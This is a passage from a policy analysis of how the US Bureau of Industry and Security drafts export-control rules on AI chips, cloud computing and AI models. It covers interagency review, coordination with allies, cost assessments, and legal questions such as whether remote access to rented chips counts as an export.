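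The order also discourages departments from holding up a decision. If a department gives no recommendation within 30 days, BIS can treat it as having no objection. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite the law and regulation behind them. Only a Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in that position, can appeal to the Advisory Committee, and only the head of the department can appeal to the Review Board. Most disputes presumably don't warrant a Cabinet secretary's signature, so they end at a lower level.

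Even so, the deadlines have not always prevented delays. In early 2025 BIS's new leadership held up license applications, including some the departments had already agreed on. A former senior official wrote to every member of the Senate Banking Committee about the hold and said in one letter that it could violate ECRA's procedures, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025). The exporters could do little, because Clinton's order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

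Officials from the other departments told GAO that they had sometimes recommended denying a license just to start a dispute, because BIS would then have to share more of its information with them. Defense officials identified seven licenses from which they said BIS had removed conditions that the Operating Committee had agreed on. BIS replied that it had removed conditions from five of them, because those conditions repeated promises the exporter had already made or didn't apply to the sale. These disputes were about licenses, but they are unlikely to have made the departments more willing to trust BIS's draft rules.

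### Drafts have none

No comparable timetable exists for rule drafts at this stage. Clinton's order covers license applications, and an older order on the Review Board, reprinted in the U.S. Code, refers to "export license matters". Clinton's order also lets the Review Board consider other export control matters "as may be appropriate", but it doesn't require the Board to do so or specify how a draft would reach the Board. ECRA calls for an interagency procedure for amending the list of controlled items but sets no time limit. The closest equivalent is OIRA's formal review, which begins only when BIS has a draft to submit.

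A department that ignores a license application for 30 days loses its say in the decision, but one that ignores a draft rule can hold it up. The department doesn't have to give reasons or find a senior official to sign an objection, and no committee chair has the job of deciding after two weeks. Someone at BIS has to notice that the draft is stuck and persuade the leadership of Commerce or the White House to intervene. That may take only a phone call if the President cares about the rule, but a technical correction could wait for months.

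A 30-day limit on reviewing drafts would probably help when a department is merely slow. It would help less when Cabinet members disagree about goals, since the dispute would only reach the President sooner. It might also produce more objections. Estevez said that BIS's rules had grown from about 30 pages to 250, and a department that can't finish reading one in time has a good reason to object as a precaution, just as some departments now recommend denying licenses in order to get information.

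A hurried review can also cause delays later. In January 2024, Eileen Albanese of BIS said that other agencies had needed time to digest the October 2023 rules. This led to more disagreement over licenses for chips and chipmaking tools, and longer waits for exporters, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Fixing Chip Licensing Delays, Not Approving 'Many' Huawei Applications, Official Says* (2024). These agencies had reviewed the rules before publication, but they had apparently accepted the text without agreeing on what it meant for particular sales, so they argued over individual license applications afterwards.

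### The emerging technologies effort

Section 1758 of ECRA requires much more consultation than usual. It covers "emerging and foundational technologies", roughly meaning new technologies that the control lists don't yet cover and older ones that important products depend on. The act doesn't define either term, beyond requiring that the technologies be essential to national security and not already on certain other lists.

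The section requires the following steps:

1. Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies identify the technologies together. They have to consider how far other countries have developed each one, what a control would do to American research, and whether it would stop the technology from spreading.
2. The public gets a chance to comment. This is a real exception, because ECRA otherwise frees export controls from the usual comment requirements.
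3. Commerce sets the controls, which must at least require a license for countries under a US arms embargo, such as China.
4. The State Department proposes the same controls to the relevant multilateral regimes, the groups of countries that agree on common control lists. If a regime hasn't adopted a control after three years, the US agency in charge decides whether to keep it.

BIS started in November 2018 with an advance notice, a step that comes before a proposed rule. In the notice, which the trade publication EMSNow reposted, BIS asked the public for criteria for identifying important emerging technologies, such as those that might have uses in weapons or intelligence collection. The notice didn't propose any controls. BIS published the matching notice on foundational technologies in August 2020, two years after the act.

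ECRA set no date for the first controls, but it set a schedule for some of the supporting work, and BIS fell behind. Under the act, BIS's advisory committee on emerging technology should meet at least every 120 days. BIS began recruiting members for a new committee in August 2018, and GAO found that it first met in May 2020. The act also requires a report to Congress at least every 180 days, but BIS had sent only ten of the 13 reports due by June 2025.

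The best-known control from this period came in January 2020, about 17 months after the act, when BIS required a license to export a type of AI software for analyzing satellite and other geographic imagery to any destination except Canada. The control was very narrow. It covered only programs that let users pick out examples of an object through a graphical interface, adjust the examples for scale, color and rotation, train a neural network on them, and then find the object in new images. A program that lacked any of these features was not covered, just as the October 2022 rule did not cover a chip that missed one of its two conditions. BIS issued the control as an interim final rule and used a temporary classification that lasts a year at a time, so that it could act before reaching any agreement with allies.

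Most of the other early controls on what BIS counted as emerging technologies came from lists that the multilateral regimes had already agreed on. In August 2022, for instance, BIS controlled software for designing an advanced type of transistor, eight months after the members of one regime agreed to control it. BIS would probably have adopted many of these controls without section 1758.

Commerce's top export control official denied that the department was slowing the work on purpose and defended its "deliberate, multilateral approach", according to Law360's *Commerce Official Defends Slow Pace Of Tech Control Rules*. This defense is partly convincing, because ECRA states that controls work best when several countries adopt them and that one country's controls are generally less effective when buyers can easily get the item elsewhere. If BIS had controlled a technology that researchers in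 Canada and Germany also had, it might mainly have moved business to those countries.

Section 1758 explicitly allows BIS to impose interim controls, including through notices to individual companies, without waiting for other countries to agree. Under the law, the State Department is supposed to seek their agreement, and the multilateral export control regimes have three years to respond. The imagery rule shows that BIS could act first when it wanted to. So the law explains why the effort needed many meetings and a round of comments, but the small number of controls was at least partly BIS's choice.

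BIS drew on the 2018 comments for the October 2022 rule, though this was not the use Congress had intended.

### Talks with allies

ECRA directs the President to seek the cooperation of other governments, which can take two main forms. In later testimony to Congress, Wolf called controls "multilateral" when one of the four main regimes adopts them by consensus, and "plurilateral" when like-minded countries coordinate them outside the regimes.

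The Wassenaar Arrangement is the regime for dual-use items. Its 42 members meet once a year and must agree unanimously to any change to the control list. Russia is a member, so since it invaded Ukraine, the arrangement has been an unpromising way to control anything of military value. A plurilateral agreement needs only the countries that make the item.

BIS had few other countries to persuade on AI chips, because American companies design most of them and its foreign direct product rules reach many chips made abroad. By contrast, a few suppliers in countries such as Japan and the Netherlands make chipmaking tools that factories can't do without, and they compete with American toolmakers. Companies told GAO that poor coordination with allies hurt the toolmakers more than the chip designers. Talks with allies therefore explain delays in rules on tools better than they explain delays in rules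 on chips.

In October 2022, BIS controlled both chips and chipmaking tools before Japan or the Netherlands had agreed to do so. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan's controls took effect on July 23, 2023, and the Dutch controls on September 1. American toolmakers therefore faced restrictions nine to eleven months before their main foreign competitors did. But the United States had controls in force while it negotiated and could show that it was willing to bear some of the cost.

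BIS revised its own controls on chipmaking tools in October 2023, after both allies had acted. This timing let BIS fit its list to existing controls and exempt certain foreign lithography machines (which print circuit patterns onto chips) from an extension of US jurisdiction if the exporting country controlled them itself. If BIS had kept to its original plan of finishing in March, it would have been writing the rule before either ally had issued its final text.

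Chinese factories also had time to buy in the months before the allied controls took effect. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, reported that China's share of its machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third. ASML said it was mostly filling older orders for machines to make less advanced chips, so stockpiling can't explain the whole increase. But the increase is roughly what one would expect when buyers know months in advance that a control is coming, and BIS gives this kind of early buying as its reason for not publishing its own drafts.

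The allied talks may also have given Nvidia more time to sell the H800 in China. Gregory Allen of CSIS pointed out at the January 2025 event that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its competitive open model on H800s. BIS released the chip rule and the tool rule on the same day, but it is unclear whether it held the chip rule back until the tool rule was ready. The reasons its officials gave for the delay in June 2023 would have slowed the chip rule anyway.

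BIS could have avoided some of the negotiation by using the foreign direct product rules to apply American controls to Japanese and Dutch machines directly. Estevez called these rules a great tool but advised against using them freely on allies, especially one that hosts American forces, when the United States "can negotiate an agreement with them". In 2024 BIS tried an incentive instead, creating a license exception for certain chipmaking tools and other items going to countries that had adopted equivalent controls.

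Allies also watch how BIS enforces its rules. Nikakhtar said the Dutch asked whether all the big American rules had "massive circumvention potential". Harrell agreed that allies notice when the United States announces tough rules and then creates many loopholes, and said this makes them less willing to adopt controls that cost their own companies money. A badly drafted threshold can therefore slow the next negotiation with allies, in addition to requiring a new rule.

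Agreement with a few countries can take longer than agreement with many. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States assembled a coalition of 38 countries to restrict exports to Russia, and Estevez said that most of this work had started before he arrived at BIS that April. He said the controls cost European countries more than they cost the United States, but the Europeans accepted them. Agreeing on controls for chipmaking tools with just Japan and the Netherlands took longer, probably because those governments were less sure they wanted them.

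## Assessing effects on national security and the economy

BIS has to assess a rule's benefits to national security and its costs to the economy, which it does separately. The security assessment largely determines what goes into the rule, while BIS does the economic one mainly because laws and executive orders require it. The public sees very little of either assessment when BIS publishes a chip rule.

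### The security case

To decide whether to control a chip, officials need to know what a buyer could do with it, which buyers would get it without a control, whether those buyers could find a substitute abroad, and whether a US control would stop them. The answers can conflict. For example, a chip might be very useful for designing weapons but still be a poor candidate for control if a foreign company sells one that is just as good.

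Section 1758 of ECRA, on emerging and foundational technologies, comes closest to legally requiring officials to consider these questions. The text on govinfo, the government's document site, lists the factors officials must weigh and the information they should use, including classified information, advice from BIS's advisory committees, and material from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies. According to BIS's web page *Emerging Technology Division*, the unit that does this work assesses how mature a technology is, whether the United States leads in it, how its supply chain works and whether other countries can supply it. The unit relies on "all-source intelligence" and global trade data.

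Listing a technology as emerging or foundational under section 1758 would also trigger mandatory filings with the investment committee, according to a report summarized in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place*. That gives BIS a reason to be careful, although the report criticized BIS for taking too long.

BIS doesn't have to use section 1758 for a chip rule. It has always been able to impose controls on its own for national security and foreign policy reasons, as the law firm Akin Gump's guide *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* notes. For the January 2026 rule on the H200, BIS cited ECRA's general powers, which don't include section 1758's list of factors. So BIS can spend as much or as little time on the security assessment as its leadership wants.

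Nobody outside the government can tell how much of the case for a chip rule rests on classified information, and the published part is short. In the H200 rule (Federal Register, 2026), BIS found the change necessary to ensure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. It didn't explain how selling the chips to China would do this, or estimate how many chips Chinese companies would buy or how good the Chinese alternatives were. Some of this secrecy is justified, since explaining how the government knows what a Chinese laboratory does with its chips could expose the source. But it also means that only officials with clearances, mostly in the departments that review the draft, can check the security case.

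BIS wrote much more about who would get the chips. An applicant has to describe how the buyer will screen its own customers and name any remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran or five other places. An independent American laboratory has to test a sample of the chips. The applicant must also show that the sale won't delay any orders from customers in the United States.

This moves part of the assessment from the rule to the license. BIS didn't have to work out in advance whether sales to China would cause shortages at home, because each exporter has to show that its own sales won't. ECRA already requires something similar, since license reviews must consider an export's effect on the US defense industrial base, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. Moving the assessment to licensing is a sensible way to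 write a rule quickly, but it leaves the harder work to the licensing officers.

### What the economic assessment has to include

The main requirement comes from Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993. It requires agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of significant rules, and to do a fuller analysis of those with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more. The order exempts rules on military and foreign affairs, but not those on exports of non-defense goods, so BIS has to comply. President Biden raised the threshold to $200 million in 2023, and President Trump revoked that change in January 2025.

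Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, BIS must estimate how long its forms take to complete and get the budget office's approval for them. Approval of a new form usually takes months, because the act requires a 60-day public comment period and then further review. BIS can avoid most of this by using a form that the budget office has already approved.

The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires agencies to analyze a rule's effects on small businesses, but only if the rule must go through public notice and comment, so the requirement normally doesn't apply to export controls.

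The newest requirement comes from Executive Order 14192, which President Trump signed in January 2025. Whenever agencies issue a new rule, they must identify at least ten existing ones for repeal. Section 5(a) exempts national security rules, and BIS used this exemption for the H200 rule, saying the rule's "primary direct benefit" was to national security. The government's *Regulatory Reform Report* lists 646 deregulatory actions and five significant regulatory actions under the order in fiscal year 2025. The only BIS entry is a rule on firearms licenses.

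Both executive orders applied when BIS issued the H200 rule in January 2026. It was a final rule, but the same duties fall away for an interim final rule on exports:

| Requirement | Applies to a chip rule issued without prior comment? | What BIS published for the H200 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Costs and benefits (Executive Order 12866) | Yes, if the rule is significant | Called the rule significant, but gave no dollar estimate |
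| Time spent on forms (Paperwork Reduction Act) | Yes | 100 more applications a year, taking 28.3 hours |
| Small-business analysis (Regulatory Flexibility Act) | No | None |
| Ten repeals per new rule (Executive Order 14192) | No, if the main direct benefit is to national security | Claimed the exemption |

Even the one numerical estimate is doubtful. BIS puts the time for an application at 29.7 minutes, so 100 applications should take 49.5 hours rather than 28.3. The 29.7 minutes is the standard figure for BIS's general application form, and it seems far too low for an application that needs laboratory tests and evidence about the US chip supply. But correcting the figure would probably have changed nothing, because BIS concluded that the extra hours fell within what the budget office had already approved.

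### Identity checks by cloud providers

BIS had to do much more for a rule on cloud computing that it proposed in January 2024. On January 19, 2021, the day before his first term ended, President Trump ordered Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Hackers were renting American servers, using them for attacks, and moving to new ones before investigators could catch up. The order relied on emergency economic powers instead of ECRA, and it specifically called for public comment.

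Commerce published an advance notice on September 24, 2021, and received 21 comments. It still had not proposed a rule more than two years later, when President Biden signed a broad order on AI on October 30, 2023. Under that order, cloud providers would have to tell Commerce when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, and make their foreign resellers check identities as well. Commerce had 90 days to propose the rules on reporting training. BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed rules under both orders 91 days after the AI order, and three years and ten days after the first order.

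Under the proposal, a provider would need a written program for checking its foreign customers and the people who own or control them. The provider would have to keep the records for two years and certify to Commerce every year that the program was up to date. A provider with good enough security practices could apply for an exemption. Commerce could also restrict access to American cloud services for particular foreign users or for customers from a whole country.

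BIS estimated the cost of each part of this separately. Its high estimate for checking new customers used these figures:

- Companies affected: 1,837
- New accounts to check per company each year: 1,000
- Time per account: 0.33 hours (about 20 minutes)
- Cost of a manager's time: $118 an hour, which is the average wage doubled to cover benefits and overhead

The total time is 1,837 × 1,000 × 0.33 = 606,210 hours a year. At $118 an hour, this costs about $71.5 million.

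For the low estimate, BIS assumed that only 20 companies would check 100 accounts each, which would cost $77,880, less than 1/900 of the high estimate. BIS didn't know how many companies resell cloud services, so for the high estimate it added all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the country to its core group of 25 providers, while acknowledging that most of the resellers probably wouldn't be affected.

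With the other parts included, such as yearly updates and help for foreign resellers, the total came to between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The upper figure exceeded the original $100 million threshold for a fuller analysis but not the $200 million threshold that applied at the time. BIS said the potential costs of attacks were "undoubtedly high" but couldn't put a dollar value on the rule's benefits, so the analysis couldn't show whether the rule was worth its cost.

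For the Paperwork Reduction Act, BIS needed a single figure for the hours companies would spend setting up the programs and running them for the first year. It appears to have averaged the low and high numbers of companies, done the same for the hours per company, and multiplied the two averages to get 245,229 hours. Averaging the low and high totals instead gives about 388,000 hours, which is more than 50 percent higher. BIS also miscalculated the government's costs. Two officials spending ten hours each on 500 notifications, at $102.30 an hour, would cost $1,023,000, but BIS printed $409,200, which is the cost of four hours each.

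The small-business analysis had little effect on the proposal. BIS considered exempting small companies but decided against it because attackers could then have used those companies to reach the rest of the network.

### Objections to the cloud proposal

Some 2021 commenters had already warned that skilled hackers would get around identity checks, and others expected foreign customers to move to providers outside the United States. Commenters raised these objections again in response to the 2024 proposal, whose comment period closed on April 29. The think tank ITIF agreed with the goal but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the proposed measures would be ineffective. SIIA (2024), writing for several technology industry associations, also questioned whether the checks would work and warned that they could make customers abroad trust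 American providers less. It preferred to develop the proposal's exemption for providers that adopt programs to deter abuse.

The warning about hackers seems right, since a professional hacker can presumably get a false identity. But BIS also wanted records that investigators could use after an attack, and even a customer with a false name leaves some trace through payments and internet addresses. The cost analysis doesn't address how much these traces would help.

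i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, concentrated on the drafting. It objected that the definition of a cloud product had no coherent scope, and that BIS hadn't explained well enough what a "risk-based" program would require. It also thought BIS had misunderstood how much providers know about their customers. These are the kinds of problems that BIS had to correct after publishing the October 2022 chip rule. Here companies could raise them before the rule bound anyone.

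SIIA wanted BIS to consider the provisions on AI training in a separate rule. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen supported the identity checks but asked BIS not to monitor AI training until it had persuaded allies to adopt matching rules. This seems a good point, because a foreign developer could otherwise avoid being reported by renting computing power from a provider in another country.

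Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* shows that the proposal was at the final rule stage in BIS's fall 2024 agenda. BIS seems to have neither issued a final rule nor formally withdrawn the proposal since then. On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's AI order. This removed the instruction behind the provisions on AI training but left the 2021 order on identity checks in place.

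BIS later dealt with part of the problem in its November 2026 remote access rule. The rule's controls on rented computing power are aimed at China and other arms-embargoed countries, while the cloud proposal would have covered foreign customers from every country. Because the rule was an export control, BIS could issue it without first publishing a proposal.

### Reports from AI developers

Biden's order also told Commerce to collect information from American companies developing the most powerful AI models. BIS first did this without a rule. On January 26, 2024, less than three months after the order, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government study whether American industry can support the national defense.

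BIS proposed to make the reporting permanent on September 11, 2024, in BIS's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The text in the Federal Register (2024) set two thresholds, and a company would have to report if it met either of them or planned to within six months:

- a training run of more than 10^26 operations
- a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations per second and connections faster than 300 gigabits per second

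The two are related. A cluster at the second threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would need 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds to reach the first, or about 12 days. (Real training runs are slower, because chips rarely get close to their maximum.)

Companies would notify BIS every quarter and then have 30 days to answer its questions. BIS would ask how they protected their models from theft, who held the model weights, and what they had found when testing for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

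BIS's assessment was short. BIS expected the rule to cover zero to 15 companies, all large, and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that would be about 333 hours each, or eight weeks of one person's time. A Commerce lawyer certified that the rule wouldn't significantly affect small businesses, so BIS didn't have to write the small-business analysis. BIS also planned to collect the reports under an existing approval for its industry surveys, so it didn't need a new one.

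Comments closed on October 11, after only 30 days. At least one commenter thought the proposal was too weak. Chaudhry (2024) wrote *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI. He asked for broader reports on safety testing, a confidential way for employees to report concerns, and a registry of large collections of chips.

This proposal was also at the final rule stage in the fall 2024 agenda, but no final rule seems to have followed. When Trump revoked the AI order, he removed the instruction to require these reports. The Defense Production Act still lets the government ask for the information, but BIS would need a new reason to do so.

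### How much time the assessments add

For a typical chip rule, the written economic assessment probably takes a few days, or at most a couple of weeks. It consists of a few standard paragraphs and an estimate of how many more license applications BIS will receive. BIS staff can write it while other departments review the draft, so it may not add to the total time.

The security assessment must take longer, but it is hard to separate from the drafting. When BIS chose 4,800 as the threshold for chips in 2022, it was also deciding which chips China should not have. The months that officials spent on workarounds in 2023 also combined assessment and drafting. If officials disagree about whether a control would work, the delay appears as slow drafting or consultation.

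The two public proposals took much longer, but assessment probably explains only a small part of the difference. The AI reporting proposal came more than ten months after Biden's order, although its economic assessment was only slightly longer than a chip rule's. The cloud proposal needed a substantial cost analysis, which could plausibly have taken a few months, but the proposal came 28 months after the advance notice. Once BIS had a deadline, it added the AI provisions within three months.

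Public comment took 91 days for the cloud proposal and 30 days for the AI reporting proposal, and BIS could not start revising either text until the comment period ended. Comments closed almost nine months before Trump revoked Biden's AI order for the cloud proposal and about three months before for the AI reporting proposal, but BIS had finished neither rule by then.

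## Legal review

Government lawyers work out which procedure a rule needs. BIS can issue a chip rule without first asking for public comment, but it had to publish its cloud proposal for comment because a presidential order called for it. The lawyers also check whether a statute allows the rule, whether the text fits the rest of the EAR, and whether its definitions would hold up in an enforcement case. Their advice is confidential, so outsiders learn most of what they know about it from the published rules and later disputes.

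The lawyers who work most closely with the drafters are in the Office of Chief Counsel for Industry and Security, which advises BIS but is part of the Commerce general counsel's office. The general counsel's staff also handle questions that affect the whole department. The Justice Department is one of the six departments that review drafts, and it later has to prosecute violations and defend the rule in court. If departments disagree about what a statute means, Justice's Office of Legal Counsel can settle the question with an opinion that the rest of the executive branch follows.

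Commerce stays legally responsible for a rule even when someone else writes it. Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the remote access rule. An expert quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) had never seen that happen with a BIS rule. BIS still had to issue it, because the EAR are Commerce's regulations.

### Authority, fit and definitions

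The Export Control Reform Act covers exports, reexports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfers of commodities, software and technology. A chip rule normally falls within the act. The proposals on cloud customers and AI developers didn't deal with exports, so the Bureau of Industry and Security relied on other laws for them.

The confusion over chips for companies headquartered in China shows why the lawyers must also check how a rule fits with the rest of the EAR. The license requirement for these companies dates from November 2023 and was originally in section 744.23, in a part of the EAR about who receives an item and how they use it. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement to section 742.6 only for the more powerful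 chips, those in 3A090.a.

From the May 2025 press release until the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its guidance on May 31, 2026, the Export Administration Regulations were less clear about more powerful chips than about weaker ones.

Definitions matter because a willful violation of ECRA can bring up to 20 years in prison, and a prosecutor has to prove that the defendant did what the text prohibits. Many controls depend on "knowledge", which under the EAR includes being aware that something is highly probable. BIS can infer this awareness from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts. Without that inference, a data center operator could escape a control by never asking who its customers are.

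BIS also had to define a "significant" amount of computing power in the remote access rule. The rule's threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 high-end chips at about 15,800 units each. If a Chinese company rents 500 such chips at each of two sites, each site provides 7.9 million units and is under the threshold, but together they provide 15.8 million. The rule therefore adds up "linked" data centers, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Lawyers will presumably argue about how closely two sites must work together to count as linked.

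A rule can also make a control easier to enforce by shifting the burden of proof. A chip factory may not know what its customer's design is for. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore created a presumption that certain advanced chips belong in 3A090.a and are meant for data centers. The factory can overcome the presumption, for example by relying on an approved chip designer, but BIS doesn't have to first prove what the chip is for. In the remote access rule, BIS reduced the number of ways to overcome the presumption.

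### The exemption from notice and comment

The main procedural shortcut is section 1762 of ECRA. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts "the functions exercised under this subchapter" from certain sections of the Administrative Procedure Act, with two exceptions that concern penalties. Those sections include 553, which sets the notice-and-comment rules, and 701 to 706, which let people challenge agency decisions in court.

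This is what the exemption does to an ordinary chip rule:

| Requirement or challenge | Does it apply? |
|---|---|
| Publishing a draft and taking comments | No |
| Waiting 30 days between publication and the effective date | No |
| A lawsuit claiming that the rule is unreasonable or badly explained | No |
| A lawsuit claiming that the rule violates the Constitution | Yes |
| A lawsuit claiming that BIS went beyond its powers under ECRA | Yes, but it is very hard to win |
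| Sending the rule to Congress | Yes |
| Offering a hearing before imposing a civil penalty | Yes |

The remote access rule, for instance, took effect on the day it was published, and BIS took public comments for the next 60 days. An ordinary agency would usually have taken comments on a draft for about 60 days, answered them, cleared the text again, and then waited another 30 days. The comment period and the 30-day wait alone would have added about three months.

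The protection from lawsuits may save more time than that. Courts can set aside an ordinary rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important objection or didn't explain its reasoning, so an agency's lawyers have good reason to insist on a long record that answers every serious comment. BIS's lawyers don't have to prepare for that kind of case. Without the protection, the January 2026 rule on the H200 would have been easy to challenge, because its finding about national security was short and unsupported.

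A company can still argue that BIS had no power to act, but it needs an unusually clear case. FedEx made this argument when it challenged Commerce's position that a carrier can be liable for helping with an illegal export without knowing the export is illegal. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the argument in 2022 because FedEx hadn't shown an extreme error, and an ordinary mistake about the law wasn't enough.

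According to a National Academies report, the 1979 export statute was the only major export control law of its time that exempted Commerce's actions from the judicial review provisions. But according to the U.S. Code (2000), Congress intended Commerce to take comments on any regulation that took effect immediately, then reissue it "in final form after public comments have been fully considered". Under ECRA, which came later, an interim final rule can stay interim indefinitely.

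BIS could probably avoid notice and comment for many chip rules even without section 1762 of ECRA. The Administrative Procedure Act has its own exception for military and foreign affairs functions, which BIS relied on after the older statute lapsed in 2001. But a company could sue over whether a particular rule qualified for that exception. Section 1762 usually lets lawyers answer the procedural question in a paragraph.

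Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) restores public comment for rules on emerging and foundational technologies, but not the right to sue over those rules. Because BIS can often use ECRA's general powers instead, whether companies get to comment beforehand can depend on which section the lawyers cite.

Under the Congressional Review Act, agencies must still report new rules to Congress, which can use a fast procedure to overturn them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Review Act*. The act normally adds a 60-day wait for a major rule, roughly one with an annual economic effect of at least $100 million, but an agency can avoid the wait by finding good cause.

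ECRA doesn't exempt export control rules from the Congressional Review Act, so GAO could object to the May 2025 press release. GAO accepted Commerce's argument that the rescission was not yet final, but treated the promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule as a separate rule because it applied to everyone, had future effect and carried out an agency policy. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) pointed out in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that GAO couldn't make BIS enforce anything. GAO's decision still added to exporters' confusion.

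### Does renting a chip count as exporting it?

Suppose a company in Shanghai rents time on H200 chips in a Malaysian data center. It sends in data over the internet, uses the chips to train a model, and downloads the model. The company gets much of what it would get from owning the chips, even though they never leave the data center.

For years BIS did not treat remote access to computing power as an export. In January 2009 it issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS took a similar view of software. A foreign customer's use of a program on an American server is not an export of the program if the customer can't download it and receives no code, license key or controlled technology.

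The text of ECRA supports this position. It defines an export mainly as the shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, and an item as a commodity, software or technology. A chip is a commodity, but renting time on one looks more like a service. Companies have also built a large business relying on BIS's published opinions, and a court would probably be reluctant to let the government punish them for following those opinions.

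The best argument for reading ECRA to cover rented chips is that the law is meant to keep certain capabilities away from certain users, and it covers transmission "in any manner". If a Chinese laboratory can train the same model on a rented chip as on one it owns, a law that covers only owned chips will often fail. I think this is a good reason for Congress to change the statute, but a weaker reason to read the existing one differently, since the statute still requires someone to transmit an item.

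The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend ECRA to let the government control remote access as well as exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The bill weakens the argument that BIS already has this power, because it suggests that many members of the House thought a new law was necessary. But courts usually give little weight to bills that have not become law, and Congress sometimes legislates to remove doubt about a power that already exists. Even if the bill became law, BIS would have to write a rule to use the new power.

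In the remote access rule, BIS avoided the question of whether renting out access to a chip is an export. It instead controlled the shipment of the chip, based on what the exporter knows about the data center's customers. Shipping a chip is clearly an export, and BIS has long made licenses depend on how the buyer will use an item.

This argument seems less convincing when a data center already has the chips and later takes on a Chinese customer, since nobody ships anything. But ECRA defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. The rule treats the new customer as such a change, so the data center needs a license. The statute's wording supports the government here, but the government still has to show that serving a new customer changes the use of a chip its owner was already renting out.

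A drawback of this approach is that the new control doesn't seem to reach chips that stay in the United States but serve customers abroad. If an American company buys chips in the United States and installs them in Texas, there is no export, reexport or in-country transfer, even if its customer is in Shanghai. BIS would need another source of authority to regulate that data center. Wiley reads the rule as greatly narrowing BIS's earlier position on cloud computing without completely overturning it.

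### Data centers that were already renting

The rule's legal basis is weaker for data centers that served Chinese companies before November 19, 2026. They need a license within 90 days to continue serving them, or they "face future export restrictions". Such a data center may have bought its chips lawfully and changed nothing since, so it is hard to say which export or transfer the license would authorize.

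The wording of the threat may reflect this difficulty. The quoted phrase is a warning that a data center that continues without a license may have trouble getting chips later, not a claim that it is breaking the law. BIS clearly has power over future shipments, and a data center that needs new chips every few years has a strong reason to cooperate, however a court would rule on the chips it already has.

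Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier data center deployments "significant but contestable". The government says the new control is "a logical extension of existing controls" because exporters already needed a license for advanced chips "for" companies headquartered in China.

Whether the earlier shipments were legal may depend on the word "for". If it covers chips that a Malaysian company owns and runs on behalf of a Chinese customer, some of those shipments needed a license and the companies involved may have broken the law. If it covers only chips that the Chinese company itself receives, the shipments were probably legal unless some other control applied. The 2009 opinion supports the narrower reading. The government's use of the word "extension" also supports it, because BIS would hardly need to extend a control to something it already covered.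 But the opinion was about providing computing power, and it contained no promise that an exporter could ignore what a chip would be used for.

BIS had already issued a policy statement on May 13, 2025, the day it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule. The statement covered its "catch-all" controls, which apply to particular uses and users regardless of the item. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes it as a warning about knowingly supplying chips for training AI models. But the controls concerned weapons and military or intelligence uses, so they didn't cover every Chinese company that rented a large number of chips.

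The May 2026 guidance only slightly clarified the position of existing data centers. BIS said that, "until further notice", the guidance didn't require "bona fide operators" who otherwise complied with the EAR to stop using or servicing their chips. Rosenbaum and Levitt noted that BIS didn't define "bona fide operators". BIS also referred companies to its procedure for reporting their own violations, which Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026) took as a possible sign of more enforcement. Vague wording does less harm in a temporary promise of leniency than in a prohibition, but an operator deciding whether to report itself would want to know what the phrase means.

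### Model weights and published code

Sending model weights abroad can clearly be an export, since a company that copies a file of weights to a server in another country has transmitted something out of the United States. BIS treated weights as technology (the meaning of the E in ECCN 4E091), and ECRA allows controls on technology.

The Export Administration Regulations don't apply to most "published" technology and software, meaning material available to the public with no restrictions on sharing it further. A developer that posts its model's weights on an open website has published them. This is the legal reason the AI Diffusion Rule covered only closed-weight models.

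Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a developer could need a license to send its model weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them for anyone to download, because BIS's regulations exclude published weights. BIS could try to close this gap by rewriting the exclusion, but it would then have to deal with the First Amendment's protection of free speech, which section 1762 can't set aside.

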